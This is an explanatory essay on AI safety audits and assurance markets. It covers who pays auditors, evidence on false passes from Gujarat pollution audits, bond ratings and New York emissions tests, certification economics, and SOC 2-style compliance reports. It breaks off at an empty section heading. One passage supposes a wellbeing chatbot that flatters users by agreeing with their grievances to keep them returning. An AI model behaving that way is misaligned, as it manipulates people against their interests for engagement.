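# When AI safety audits serve the institution that pays and not the person who uses the model

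## Who buys an AI safety audit and who lives with the result

An AI safety audit examines an AI system, or the organisation behind it, against stated criteria. Companies that make or buy AI products commission audits to satisfy customers, investors and regulators, or to find faults before someone else does. Usually the audited company chooses the auditor, agrees the criteria and pays the fee. The people who use the system take no part in this and seldom see the report, although a bad answer harms them first.

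An audit that a company buys for its own sake can still protect users, because the company and its users often want to avoid the same accidents. But when their interests differ, even an honest and competent audit can leave out the risks that matter most to users, because nobody who set its criteria had a reason to include them.

### Evaluation, audit, certification and assurance

People often use "auditing", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably, and the confusion leads them to expect different things from the same exercise, according to *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey of the field for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil liberties group. Bogen wrote that commercial developers tend to see such exercises as a way to manage business risk, while public-interest groups want them to uncover harm to society and help regulators enforce the law.

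An evaluation tests what an AI system does and may or may not include a verdict. A team that sends a chatbot 500 messages about insomnia and records how often it recommends a doctor has run an evaluation. An audit judges the system against criteria. For example, an examiner compares the 500 answers with a clinical guideline and concludes whether the chatbot follows it. Certification is a formal statement, often a badge on a website, that a product or organisation meets a standard. Assurance is the general name for all of these. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), describes it as measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems. For example, a vendor might send a customer its test results, audit reports and certificates.

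"Certification" can also mean the recognition of a professional's competence, which is how Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) use it in *Going pro?*, a study of the assurance trade. A user who sees the word on a website may not know whether the vendor means a certified auditor or a certified chatbot. Accreditation is when an official body, in Britain the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, checks that the organisations doing the checking are competent.

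The value of any of these exercises to a given reader also depends on its scope and on how independent the examiner is of the company. Scope covers the systems, versions, risks and period examined. An audit of data security in March gives no evidence about the quality of medical advice in June. On independence, Groves and colleagues use "first-party assurance" for a company checking itself and "second-party assurance" for an outside examiner working under contract to that company. They reserve "third-party" for examiners with no such contract, though they concede that the distinction is less clear in practice. Commercial usage is looser, and the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) applies "third-party" to firms that sell assurance services to clients. Readers therefore cannot tell from the phrase "independent third-party audit" who paid. Bogen suggests looking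 at who controls which systems the examiner may see, which questions the examiner may ask, and how much of the answer becomes public.

### Five roles and one wellbeing chatbot

In a hypothetical example, a frontier lab, one of the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, sells a vendor access to its model. The vendor uses the model to build a wellbeing chatbot, adding its own instructions and a promise of confidential support with stress, sleep and low mood. It sells yearly subscriptions to employers, and one employer offers the chatbot free to its staff. One evening an employee writes to it about a tight chest and three weeks of bad sleep.

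Any examination of this product involves five roles. The auditee is the company whose system or practices the auditor examines. The payer funds the work. The relying party uses the result to make a decision. The affected user uses the system and bears the harm if it behaves badly. One party can hold several roles. When the vendor hires a firm to examine the chatbot, the vendor is both auditee and payer, the firm is the auditor, the employer is the relying party, and the employee is the affected user.

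Several checks may take place before the employee uses the model. The lab tests its model before release, largely at its own expense. Its managers read the full results, while the vendor sees only what the lab chooses to publish. A public body may also test the model. Britain's AI Security Institute tests some frontier models, but *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that it has no legal power to demand them and relies on the labs' goodwill. Tests at this stage cover the underlying model but cannot cover the vendor's instructions, which the vendor may not have written yet.

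The vendor then pays for its own checks. It might buy a review of its data security and management procedures, which the employer's purchasing department reads. It might also buy a check of the model's answers. *Big Four firms race to develop audits for AI products* (Kissin, Financial Times, 2025) reported that the accountancy firm PwC already examines clients' chatbots for accuracy and bias. The employer may also send the vendor a questionnaire, which takes some staff time, and its lawyers read the replies.

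The employee doesn't pay for the audit and sees none of it, except perhaps a badge on the sign-up page. Suppose the chatbot attributes the employee's tight chest to stress and suggests a breathing exercise, but the cause is a heart problem. The employee has to live with the illness, while the employer covers some sick leave, the vendor may lose a contract, and the lab will probably never hear about it.

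It would help somewhat if the employer, rather than the vendor, hired the auditor. The company being audited would no longer be paying the auditor, who would have less reason to please it. But the criteria would then be the employer's. Auditor independence means freedom from financial, employment or management ties that could sway the findings. It does not determine the beneficiary, which is the party whose interests the criteria, the report and the remedies protect. An auditor can be wholly independent of the vendor and still address only the employer's concerns.

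### Where the employer's interests and the employee's meet and part

On some risks, the employer's interests match the employee's. If an attacker copies the chat logs, strangers learn about the employee's panic attacks or drinking, while the employer faces angry staff, legal costs and questions from regulators. The vendor may lose its other customers. All three want the logs secure, so a security audit benefits the employee even when the vendor buys it to win a contract.

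Much the same is true of an answer bad enough to reach the newspapers. DSIT found that most buyers of assurance want to limit damage to their reputation, and that business leaders thought mainly of physical, economic and psychological harm, which can cause such damage. Concern for reputation therefore covers a fair part of what users fear. It is weakest for harm that outsiders cannot see or trace to the product.

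Flattery is one such harm. Suppose the chatbot agrees whenever the employee writes that the manager is impossible or the partner is ungrateful, and never suggests reconsidering. The conversations feel good, and the employee comes back every night. The vendor's usage figures rise, and the employer takes this as a sign that the benefit works when deciding whether to renew. Meanwhile, the employee may be growing more isolated, or staying in a quarrel that a franker adviser would have helped to end, but nobody in the chain of payment loses anything they would notice.

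Incentives are more mixed when the chatbot's advice delays care. Untreated illness also hurts the employer through absence and poor work, so the employer has some reason to want the employee with the tight chest to see a doctor. But that harm may come months later, after the employee has left, and few people would connect it with one evening's chat. The vendor may even have a reason to prefer fewer referrals if it sold the chatbot as a way to spend less on counselling.

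Employers and employees have directly conflicting interests in what the employer is told. An employer might like to know which teams are under strain, and a vendor might offer a monthly summary as a selling point. In a team of four, a summary that lists one person with suicidal thoughts nearly identifies that person. Yet the contract allows the summary, and a security auditor who checks that data go only to authorised recipients will record a pass, because the employer is one. An employee who trusted the promise of confidentiality would consider the same summary a leak.

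The usual arrangement can be defended for faults that users can detect, because staff will stop using a chatbot that treats them badly, and vendors know it. DSIT's research gives reason to doubt that this defence works for other faults. It found limited public awareness of AI risks and concluded that consumers' purchases give businesses no clear signal about which risks matter. In the example, the signal is even weaker because the employee doesn't make the purchase.

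In focus groups with 35 members of the public, DSIT's researchers found that people judged a technology by shortcuts such as a familiar brand, word of mouth or a certification mark, although they wanted more detail for high-risk uses. An employee may therefore see a chatbot's security badge without seeing the audit report, and may well conclude that the chatbot gives sound advice, even though the auditor never examined its advice. The employee lacks conduct assurance, which is evidence about how a model treats the person using it, gathered and reported for that person's benefit.

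### Three families of protection

Three kinds of arrangement might supply such evidence, or make up for its absence.

Compliance products, such as certificates, self-assessment forms and software, help a company show that it has the right procedures. Groves and colleagues describe dashboards that collect a company's data and automatically report on its compliance with laws such as the EU's AI Act. A third-party audit, in the looser commercial sense, means that an outside firm or body examines a system or organisation and reaches a finding. Consumer protection law, by contrast, forbids misleading and unfair treatment of customers whether or not anyone has ordered an audit, and public authorities can investigate without the company's invitation. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which brings together several British regulators, notes that its members have powers to investigate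 firms and hold them accountable for how their AI systems operate.

| Family | Who starts it | Who pays | Who can act on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance products for businesses | The vendor, often because a corporate customer asks | The vendor | The corporate customer, by signing or refusing the contract |
| Third-party audits | The auditee, a large customer, or a law that requires an audit | Usually the auditee | The auditee and the relying party; a regulator where the law gives it a role |
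| Consumer protection law | A regulator, or a user who complains or sues | The public for a regulator's case; the claimant's side for a private one | A regulator or court; the user, where the law allows a private claim |

The affected user appears only in the last row, and the wellbeing chatbot may not fit even there. The employee did not buy it, so whether they count as a consumer depends on the country's law.

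The families also differ in timing. A certificate or an audit can come before the product reaches anyone, while a consumer protection case usually begins after somebody has complained or been harmed. The law may therefore compensate the employee with the heart condition without preventing the bad answer. The threat of a case can still change what a vendor does beforehand, including which audits it buys.

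### The size of the assurance market

The UK government has published figures on the trade behind the first two families. In November 2024, DSIT estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance goods and services in the UK, with about 12,572 employees. Of these, 225 were AI developers, 182 were diversified firms that sold assurance alongside other things, 84 were assurance specialists and 33 were AI adopters that did assurance in-house. A 2023 government study had identified only 17 specialists.

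DSIT put the trade's gross value added at £1.01 billion. This is roughly the value of firms' output minus the cost of the goods and services they bought to produce it. Some accounts, including *Where are we now with AI assurance?* (2025) from ICAEW, the accountants' professional body, mistakenly call the figure revenue. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* put the gross value added of the whole British AI sector at £11.8 billion, nearly twelve times as much, though the two studies were separate and some firms probably appear in both.

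The 2025 roadmap repeated the count of 524 firms and the £1.01 billion, and projected £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption come down. DSIT's earlier projection, which assumed growth would continue at its recent pace, was £6.53 billion. Cavanaugh and Camilleri still relied on the same estimates of jobs and value in November 2026. There is a newer official count for AI security, a neighbouring trade. The UK government's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* reports that officials identified 66 providers in a 2025 study and 111 in a 2026 one.

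Who supplies assurance matters more to users than how large the market is. Developers are the largest group of suppliers, and the roadmap acknowledges that third-party firms have a relatively small share. DSIT's explanation is that assurance requires access to models, which developers already have. It also warns that in-house suppliers may accept a different level of risk than the system's users would, and so may misjudge how much to invest in assurance. Members of its focus groups said they would not trust assurance only from a profit-seeking developer. The count of suppliers excludes charities, universities and research institutes because they provide no commercial services, so it misses many of the organisations most likely to test a chatbot on users' behalf.

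Demand comes mainly from other businesses. The trade association techUK reported in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) that investors were asking for assurance evidence, insurers were weighing it in decisions about cover, and purchasing departments were starting to write AI governance into contracts. Deloitte, EY and PwC told Kissin in 2025 that they were preparing to enter the market. A Deloitte partner expected individual consumers to want assurance too, once they relied on AI for their health or finances, but the services Kissin described were for corporate clients.

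By a standard economic argument, such a market might undersupply what users need because some of the benefits go to people other than the buyer. *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*, Frontier Economics' summary of its study behind the official estimate, lists these "positive externalities" among the barriers to growth. A vendor that tests whether its wellbeing chatbot delays care bears the whole cost of the test, while much of the benefit goes to employees who pay the vendor nothing. The vendor will therefore tend to buy less of that testing than those employees would choose.

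## How being chosen and paid by the audited company changes an auditor's findings

Suppose the vendor of the wellbeing chatbot does pay for a test of its medical advice, and the audit firm finds that the chatbot often attributes warning signs such as a tight chest to stress. The vendor wants a pass to show to employers and can hire a different firm next year. The partner who writes up the findings may be tempted to issue a false pass, a finding that a product meets the criteria when it doesn't.

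### When a false pass pays

A calculating auditor would set what a false pass earns against what it risks. It pays when

d × V > q × P

Here d is the increase in the chance that the client rehires the auditor, and V is the value of that future work. The chance that somebody detects the false pass is q, and P is the penalty if they do, including fines, a lost licence and lost reputation.

In a hypothetical example, a false pass raises an auditor's chance of being rehired by 40 percentage points (d = 0.4), the future work is worth $500,000, and detection would cost the auditor $1 million.

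| Arrangement | Expected gain (d × V) | Expected cost (q × P) | Does a false pass pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client chooses the auditor, 5% chance of detection | $200,000 | $50,000 | Yes, by $150,000 |
| Client chooses the auditor, 25% chance of detection | $200,000 | $250,000 | No, honesty is better by $50,000 |
| Someone else assigns auditors at random, 5% chance of detection | $0 | $50,000 | No, honesty is better by $50,000 |

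With these numbers, the auditor breaks even at a 20% chance of detection. If auditors are assigned at random, the finding no longer affects who gets next year's contract, so d is zero and even weak checking is enough to deter.

That last result is a little too optimistic, because the model leaves out the cost of doing the audit. If an auditor saves $60,000 by inventing the results instead of testing, and the chance of detection is still 5%, a false pass is profitable again, even under random assignment. The client could also offer a bribe. Random assignment therefore also requires some checking of auditors' work and a fee that covers the cost of doing it.

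V can be much larger than the audit fee, because a big accountancy firm may also hope to sell the client tax advice or consulting. The value of d depends on the competition, since an auditor loses more business over a strict finding when the client can easily find a more lenient auditor.

### Factory audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on changing these incentives comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 the state's High Court began requiring yearly audits of plants with high potential to pollute. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's air emissions and waste water, and reported to the plant and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

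Many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit (roughly $480 at the time), while proper measurement at a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000. This happened even though audit teams needed recertification every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certification for filing inaccurate reports.

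Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this system for some plants and not others. Their two-year trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. A lottery left 240 of them, the control group, under the existing rules and put 233 in a treatment group with four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
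- Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, and the plant paid them nothing.
- Engineering colleges back-checked 20% of the readings, which means that they repeated the measurement to see whether the auditor had told the truth. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would repeat. Half of the back-checks took place within ten days of the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

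Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to control plants so the researchers could compare reported and true pollution under both systems.

Under the old system, the auditors' reports were badly wrong. For suspended particulates, a form of air pollution, auditors reported that 93% of control plants were within the legal limit. About 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit. In the back-checks, only 19% of readings fell in that range, and 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings wrongly showed a plant to be within the limit.

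The reforms cut false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, but didn't eliminate them. Treatment auditors still reported 39% of particulate readings in the suspicious band, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

The same audit firms reported more truthfully under the new system than under the old one, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest auditors. Some firms worked in both groups at the same time, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms with itself and found that it was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new system than at a control plant.

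About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the treatment group than at plants in the control group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the drop was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

The regulator's habits probably explain this pattern. When its own inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so in under 10%, so only the worst polluters had much to fear from an accurate audit. The team also tested extra government inspections. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report for one of the trial's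 funders, gives preliminary results. Doubling inspections from two to four a year produced more citations but did not significantly reduce pollution. The team attributed this to the several steps that still separated an inspection from any sanction.

The trial alone can't show that auditees should not pay auditors, though people sometimes cite it for that, because every treatment plant got the whole package and the effect of the central pool can't be separated from the rest. Duflo and colleagues considered the sample too small to test each part separately, and they doubted that some parts would work alone. An auditor could pocket a higher fee or share it with the plant if there were no back-checks, and a reputation for leniency would still win business if auditors were not randomly assigned. Reported pollution in the treatment group jumped when the bonus began, while reports in the control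 group stayed flat, which is some evidence that the bonus had its own effect. This evidence is weaker than the main comparison because the researchers did not randomise the timing of the bonus.

Back-checking would be harder for a chatbot in some respects. Two laboratories that measure the same chimney ten days apart can expect similar numbers, but a chatbot can answer the same question differently twice, and the vendor may have updated it in the meantime. The second examiner would need the same version and enough repeated conversations to tell a false report from ordinary variation. Rerunning a set of conversations is probably cheaper than sending engineers to a factory, though. A back-check also doesn't ensure that a regulator will act on the result, as the plants in Gujarat had good reason to fear theirs would.

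### Bond ratings before and after the payer changed

A change at the rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) comes closer to isolating the effect of payment. A bond rating estimates how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay S&P for its ratings, but in July 1974 it began charging the issuers, the companies whose bonds it rated. Its rival Moody's had switched four years earlier.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. When only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. Using Moody's ratings as a benchmark controlled for any general change in bond quality.

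Ratings rose by about a fifth of a category on average. This cut the interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, saving the issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 money. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. This matches the inequality above, since those cases had the most business at stake. S&P did not switch at random, and it may have changed other things in 1974, but a general change in its methods would not obviously have favoured those bonds alone.

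More recent evidence is mixed. *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compared three agencies that issuers pay with Egan-Jones, which investors pay. S&P, which issuers now pay, was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones. Fitch, also paid by issuers, was less strict than Egan-Jones, with similar or lower accuracy. Qin and Zhou concluded that neither way of paying produces stricter or more accurate ratings.

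The two findings are compatible. Jiang and colleagues followed one agency through a change of payer, while Qin and Zhou compared agencies that differ in many other ways, such as their size and methods. The first design is better for detecting the effect of payment. The second suggests that this effect is small enough for a good agency paid by issuers to outperform a weaker one paid by investors. When choosing between two AI auditors, their competence probably matters as well as who pays them.

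Readers who pay also have interests of their own. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) points out that an investor who already owns a bond may want a favourable rating more than an accurate one. An employer could be in a similar position if it hires an auditor after announcing the wellbeing chatbot to 5,000 staff. The managers who chose the product might not welcome a report that it gives dangerous advice.

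### Emissions tests and competition

Competition between auditors may well improve the service for the auditor's client. New York State licenses private garages, petrol stations and car dealers to test vehicle emissions. It sets the price of a test, which was about $27 in the New York metropolitan area and $11 elsewhere during the period studied, so stations can't compete by charging less. Most of them also do repairs, which are worth far more than the test. The owner of a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for example, could expect to spend over $2,200 a year on service and repairs.

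*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed about 28 million tests at 11,423 of these stations from 2007 to 2010. Each extra rival within a fifth of a mile of a station was associated with a rise of about 0.07 percentage points in the chance that a car passed. The figure was similar after the researchers adjusted for the car's model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood. Because 93% of cars passed anyway, they estimated that one more competitor led a station to pass about one in every 100 cars that should have failed.

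Areas with many stations might differ from areas with few in other ways, so the researchers looked at 442 stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of police departments and universities. These stations had no customers to lose, and nearby rivals did not make them more lenient. Other stations did lose customers by being strict, as an owner whose car failed was 11% less likely to return the next year. New stations, which had few regular customers, responded to competition with more leniency than established ones.

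Nobody retested the cars, so the study can't identify particular false passes as the back-checks in Gujarat did. Its evidence is a pattern across millions of tests that is hard to explain without false passes and that appeared despite active enforcement. In 2010 the state made nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks, at least one per station, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109 more.

This matters because governments want to expand the young AI audit industry, where specialist assurance firms now compete with large accountancy firms as well as each other. If vendors can shop around and employers can't tell a strict audit from a lenient one, adding more auditors may make the average audit weaker. AI auditors can also undercut each other on price, which the New York stations couldn't, and the Gujarat audits show what can happen when the price falls below the cost of the work.

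### Bias without a lie, and the law after Enron

An auditor may also give a false pass without knowing it is false. Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein (1997) and Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore (2002), both cited by Duflo and colleagues, argue that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Such an auditor reads doubtful evidence in the client's favour and sincerely believes the result.

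Penalties would do less to prevent a biased finding that the auditor believes is true, because the auditor has no reason to consider the risk of being caught. In Gujarat, firms with the same staff reported differently once their incentives changed, which counts partly against this pessimistic view. But those auditors were comparing a pollutant concentration with a regulatory limit, and some were apparently making up readings, which they could simply stop doing.

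Judging a chatbot leaves more room for honest error. Suppose it tells the employee with the tight chest to try a breathing exercise and "speak to a professional if this continues". One examiner may count this as a referral to a doctor, and another as a delay in getting care. If the vendor's product manager has spent three weeks explaining how carefully the team wrote that sentence, the examiner may come to find the first reading natural. Several such judgements could turn a fail into a pass without anyone lying.

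In financial auditing, the best-known response to such conflicts followed the 2001 collapse of Enron, an American energy company whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also sold it consulting services. In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which restricted the other services an auditor may sell to a company it audits. The act also put the auditors of public companies under an oversight board that decides who may do this work, investigates auditors and fines them.

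In the model, the restriction on consulting reduces V, and the board raises q and P. But d remains, because the audited company is still the auditor's customer. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, testified in favour of making companies change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea. A narrower reform came in 2008, when New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the rating agencies to agree to charge upfront for their ratings. An agency that has already been paid doesn't lose that fee by giving a poor rating, though it may still lose the next year's. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

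AI assurance has the same mixture of services, since many of the suppliers that DSIT counted also sell other things. A firm that helps a vendor write its safety procedures and later audits them is partly assessing its own work, and could lose both contracts if the client is unhappy.

### How far reputation can discipline an auditor

Defenders of the usual arrangement can accept the model and argue that P is very large. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness of issuer-paid vs. investor-paid ratings* records the argument that a rating agency's business depends so heavily on investors' confidence that no single fee would be worth risking it. The same could apply to a global accountancy firm, which would be foolish to risk its reputation for one chatbot vendor's fee.

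Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors have better incentives to be accurate in markets with a few large firms, and they found some evidence that even in Gujarat, auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. But they add that very concentrated markets in the United States have not kept reporting reliable without regulatory oversight. The change at S&P also suggests that reputation is not enough, since S&P had a famous name to protect in 1974 and its ratings still rose.

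An auditor has a reputation for accuracy among people who rely on its reports and another for being easy to deal with among the companies that hire it. Its reputation for accuracy matters only if someone discovers an error, traces it to the auditor and takes business away. Bond defaults are public, and investors can look up who gave the bond a high rating. When attackers copy a chatbot's logs, the employer will probably ask who approved the vendor's security, so reputation gives some protection in that case.

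It gives much less for bad advice, because people seldom trace that kind of harm to the chatbot, let alone to its auditor. Unless somebody collects such cases and publishes them with the auditor's name, P remains small for the errors that matter most to users.

### The economic case for letting the seller pay

Some economists argue that a certificate can give buyers more information when the seller pays for it. This is a stronger defence of the usual arrangement than the one based on reputation.

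*Certification and Market Transparency* (Stahl and Strausz, 2017) models a market with one seller, one buyer and a certifier. The seller knows whether its product is good or bad, but the buyer doesn't. When the seller pays for certification, a seller with a good product buys a certificate to justify a high price, and a seller with a bad product doesn't, because the product would fail. The buyer can then infer from a missing certificate that the product is probably bad. In the model, the buyer ends up fully informed.

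When the buyer pays, there is no such signal. A bad seller sometimes copies the good seller's high price and hopes the buyer won't check. Checking costs money, so the buyer checks only sometimes, and some bad products get through. The certifier's incentives are also worse. Buyers pay most for a check when they are most uncertain, so a profit-seeking certifier sets a price that keeps them uncertain.

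In the chatbot case, good vendors would buy tests, and employers would become suspicious of vendors that hadn't. This is an advantage of having vendors pay, and a reason not to assume that making employers pay would be better. But it depends on several assumptions.

The most important assumption in Stahl and Strausz's model is that the certifier always tells the truth. They call capture, meaning improper influence over the certifier, a primary concern but deliberately leave it out. They conclude that switching to investor-paid bond ratings makes sense only if capture is significantly worse when issuers pay. The model therefore can't be used to determine whether payment corrupts findings. The evidence from Gujarat, New York and S&P addresses that question.

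They also assume that the seller knows the quality of its product. A vendor knows whether it encrypts its chat logs but may have no idea how often its chatbot delays medical care, so a vendor that hasn't bought a test may just never have thought of one. Another assumption is that certification is voluntary. Most AI audits are, but where a law makes every vendor buy one, having an audit no longer distinguishes the good vendors.

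Finally, in the model, the same person reads the certificate, pays for the product and uses it. An employer may read the certificate and refuse the contract, but the employee who uses the product does neither. Even if the rest of the model held, the market would become transparent to employers, on the qualities they care about.

Stahl and Strausz also found an exception, in which payment by the buyer can leave society better off if a subsidy lets buyers get a check for less than it costs. Bad sellers then behave because a check is always likely enough, even if buyers don't run one every time. Stahl and Strausz mention non-profit and state-subsidised testers of consumer products as possible examples.

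An honest certifier may still choose to reveal very little. *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) showed that in some markets, a certifier with no competitors earns most by revealing only whether a product exceeds a minimal standard. Suppose products range evenly in value from 0 to 100, and the certifier gives its badge to anything above the very bottom. Buyers assume that a product without the badge is worthless and that one with it is worth 50 on average. Every seller therefore needs the badge, and the certifier can charge almost 50 for it. The badge is accurate, but it doesn't help buyers tell a product worth 90 from one worth 10.

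Lizzeri also found that competition among certifiers can lead them to reveal everything, which seems to contradict the New York results. The results differ because buyers in Lizzeri's setting use the certificate to decide what to pay, so sellers of good products want an informative one. Drivers in New York wanted a pass, and nobody was offering more for a car that had passed a strict test. Competition might make AI audits more informative if employers read the reports and pay more for products that did well. If purchasing departments check only that a product has been audited, vendors will look for the cheapest and easiest pass.

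Stahl and Strausz note that Lizzeri's result depends on two conditions: the certifier charges the same fee whatever the certificate says, and better information changes who gets the money but not how much value trade creates. The second condition fails for medical advice, since an employer who learned that a chatbot misses heart problems could prevent harm by buying a different one. So the theory doesn't imply that AI certificates must be uninformative, but it does give reason not to treat a badge's popularity as evidence that it is informative.

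Pass-or-fail results may be common even with better certifiers. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) found in *Test Design and Minimum Standards* that simple pass-or-fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose what information to provide, and that a planner acting for society would set a higher standard. According to *Coarse Grades*, a study of certification, the voluntary Energy Star label on American appliances shows only that a product met a standard for low energy use, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label gives its actual consumption and expected cost. The equivalent choice for the chatbot would be between a badge and a statement that it failed to suggest a doctor in 40 of 500 test conversations.

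The newer model in *Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) fits AI better because it assumes that the seller has only a rough idea of its product's quality, rather than exact knowledge. A certifier can therefore draw out what the seller already believes and, separately, test the product to find out things that nobody knew.

Celik and Strausz show that a monopoly certifier will fully reveal how confident sellers are in their products without testing anything. It offers the same certificate at many prices, and buyers see which price a seller chose to pay and value the product accordingly. In their worked example, if a product known to be good creates a surplus of 1, a seller who is 50% sure its product is good pays 0.25 for the certificate, and a seller who is 90% sure pays 0.81. Each seller just breaks even, and the certifier keeps the fees.

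A certifier has reason to limit testing even if tests cost nothing to run. A revealing test is worth most to sellers who are confident of passing. If the certifier offers one to less confident sellers at a price they will accept, the confident sellers will want that deal too, and the certifier has to give up some profit to keep them on a more expensive one. So it offers less testing than would be best for society, and in the worked example it offers none.

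The model has a single certifier, and everyone sees both what the seller bought and the result. Neither is generally true of AI, where vendors can choose among auditors and often keep reports private. Still, the model describes a gap that users of a wellbeing chatbot might recognise. An audit can show that the vendor is confident in its product and has documents to prove it, even if nobody has counted how often the chatbot tells people with chest pain to relax.

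## Compliance certificates sold to businesses

When a vendor tries to sell the wellbeing chatbot to a large employer, the first request for assurance will probably come from the purchasing department, which wants to know how the vendor protects data. An industry helps vendors answer. In June 2026 one company in it, Scytale, used billboards and an LED truck during New York's Tech Week to remind start-ups that their next customer might ask for a SOC 2 report they didn't have. Constantin (2026) wrote in *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what's actually killing deals* that AI start-ups were losing sales because they lacked these reports.

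A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on a company's controls over its customers' data. AI vendors can also seek certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, or to AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents (systems that take actions as well as answer questions).

| | SOC 2 | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the examiner looks at | Controls over customers' data | The organisation's policies and routines for managing AI | The safeguards and behaviour of a particular AI agent |
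| How often | Usually every year | At least yearly, with a full renewal every three years | Every year, with technical tests each quarter |
| Who gives the result | An accountancy firm | A certification body | The company behind the standard, using an outside firm's audit |
| Who may read it | Customers, prospective customers, business partners and regulators | Anyone may see the certificate; the vendor decides who sees the audit report | Anyone may see the certificate; a customer can ask the vendor for the report |

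### From a sales call to a signed contract

The vendor usually picks whichever standard its customers ask for. American companies tend to want SOC 2, while those elsewhere often want ISO/IEC 27001, an older information security standard. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the cybersecurity executive Zeltser says the clearest reason for a vendor to get AIUC-1 would be that buyers ask for it.

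Suppose the employer asks for a SOC 2 report. The vendor has 30 staff and no compliance department, so it subscribes to preparation software. The software supplies template policies, lists the tasks to complete and connects to the vendor's cloud accounts, where it can record, for example, whether the database of chat logs is encrypted. Without it, the vendor may have to send its auditor dozens of screenshots and spreadsheets. Even accountants who distrust the companies selling the software think collecting evidence automatically is an improvement, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility* (2026). Most of these companies aren't accountancy firms and can't sign a SOC 2 report, so some refer their customers to firms that can.

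The vendor then describes its system and lists its controls, the specific measures it relies on. For example, it might close staff accounts within a day of the person leaving. The auditor decides how to test this, perhaps by picking five of the 12 people who left during the year and comparing their leaving dates with the login records. If one account stayed open for a month, the report should list it as an exception, but the auditor's overall opinion can still be favourable.

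Once it has the report, the vendor adds a badge to its website, often on a "trust page" that lists its security measures. The employer's purchasing department asks for the full report and may also send a questionnaire. A careful reader checks whether the report covers the chatbot rather than another product and looks up the exceptions, while a busy one only notes that a report exists. Either can then approve the contract, and the staff get an invitation to sign up.

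### What a SOC 2 report covers

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) introduced SOC reports in 2011. A SOC 2 report can cover up to five subjects: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is required, so two vendors with the same badge may have bought different examinations. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, commonly three to 12 months.

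A SOC 2 report is an accountant's professional opinion on controls that the vendor itself listed. It is not a certification, though vendors often call themselves "SOC 2 certified". The AICPA's Amy Pawlicki discusses this distinction in *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* (Journal of Accountancy, 2026).

The report contains detailed and sometimes proprietary information about the vendor's systems, so Sensiba's guide *Understanding SOC 3 Reports* warns against sharing it publicly. Employees normally may not read it, although their employer may. A vendor can also buy a SOC 3 report, a summary it may show to anyone.

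None of this concerns the chatbot's advice, including "processing integrity", which means that a system processes data completely and accurately, as a payroll system must when it turns hours into wages. The AICPA has proposed changes to the criteria and is taking comments until mid-January, the Journal of Accountancy reports. KPMG expects the new version to cover emerging technologies such as AI. Auditors might then check, for example, who has to approve a change to the chatbot's underlying model, but they still wouldn't examine the answers that the new model gives.

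### ISO/IEC 42001 and the bodies that certify it

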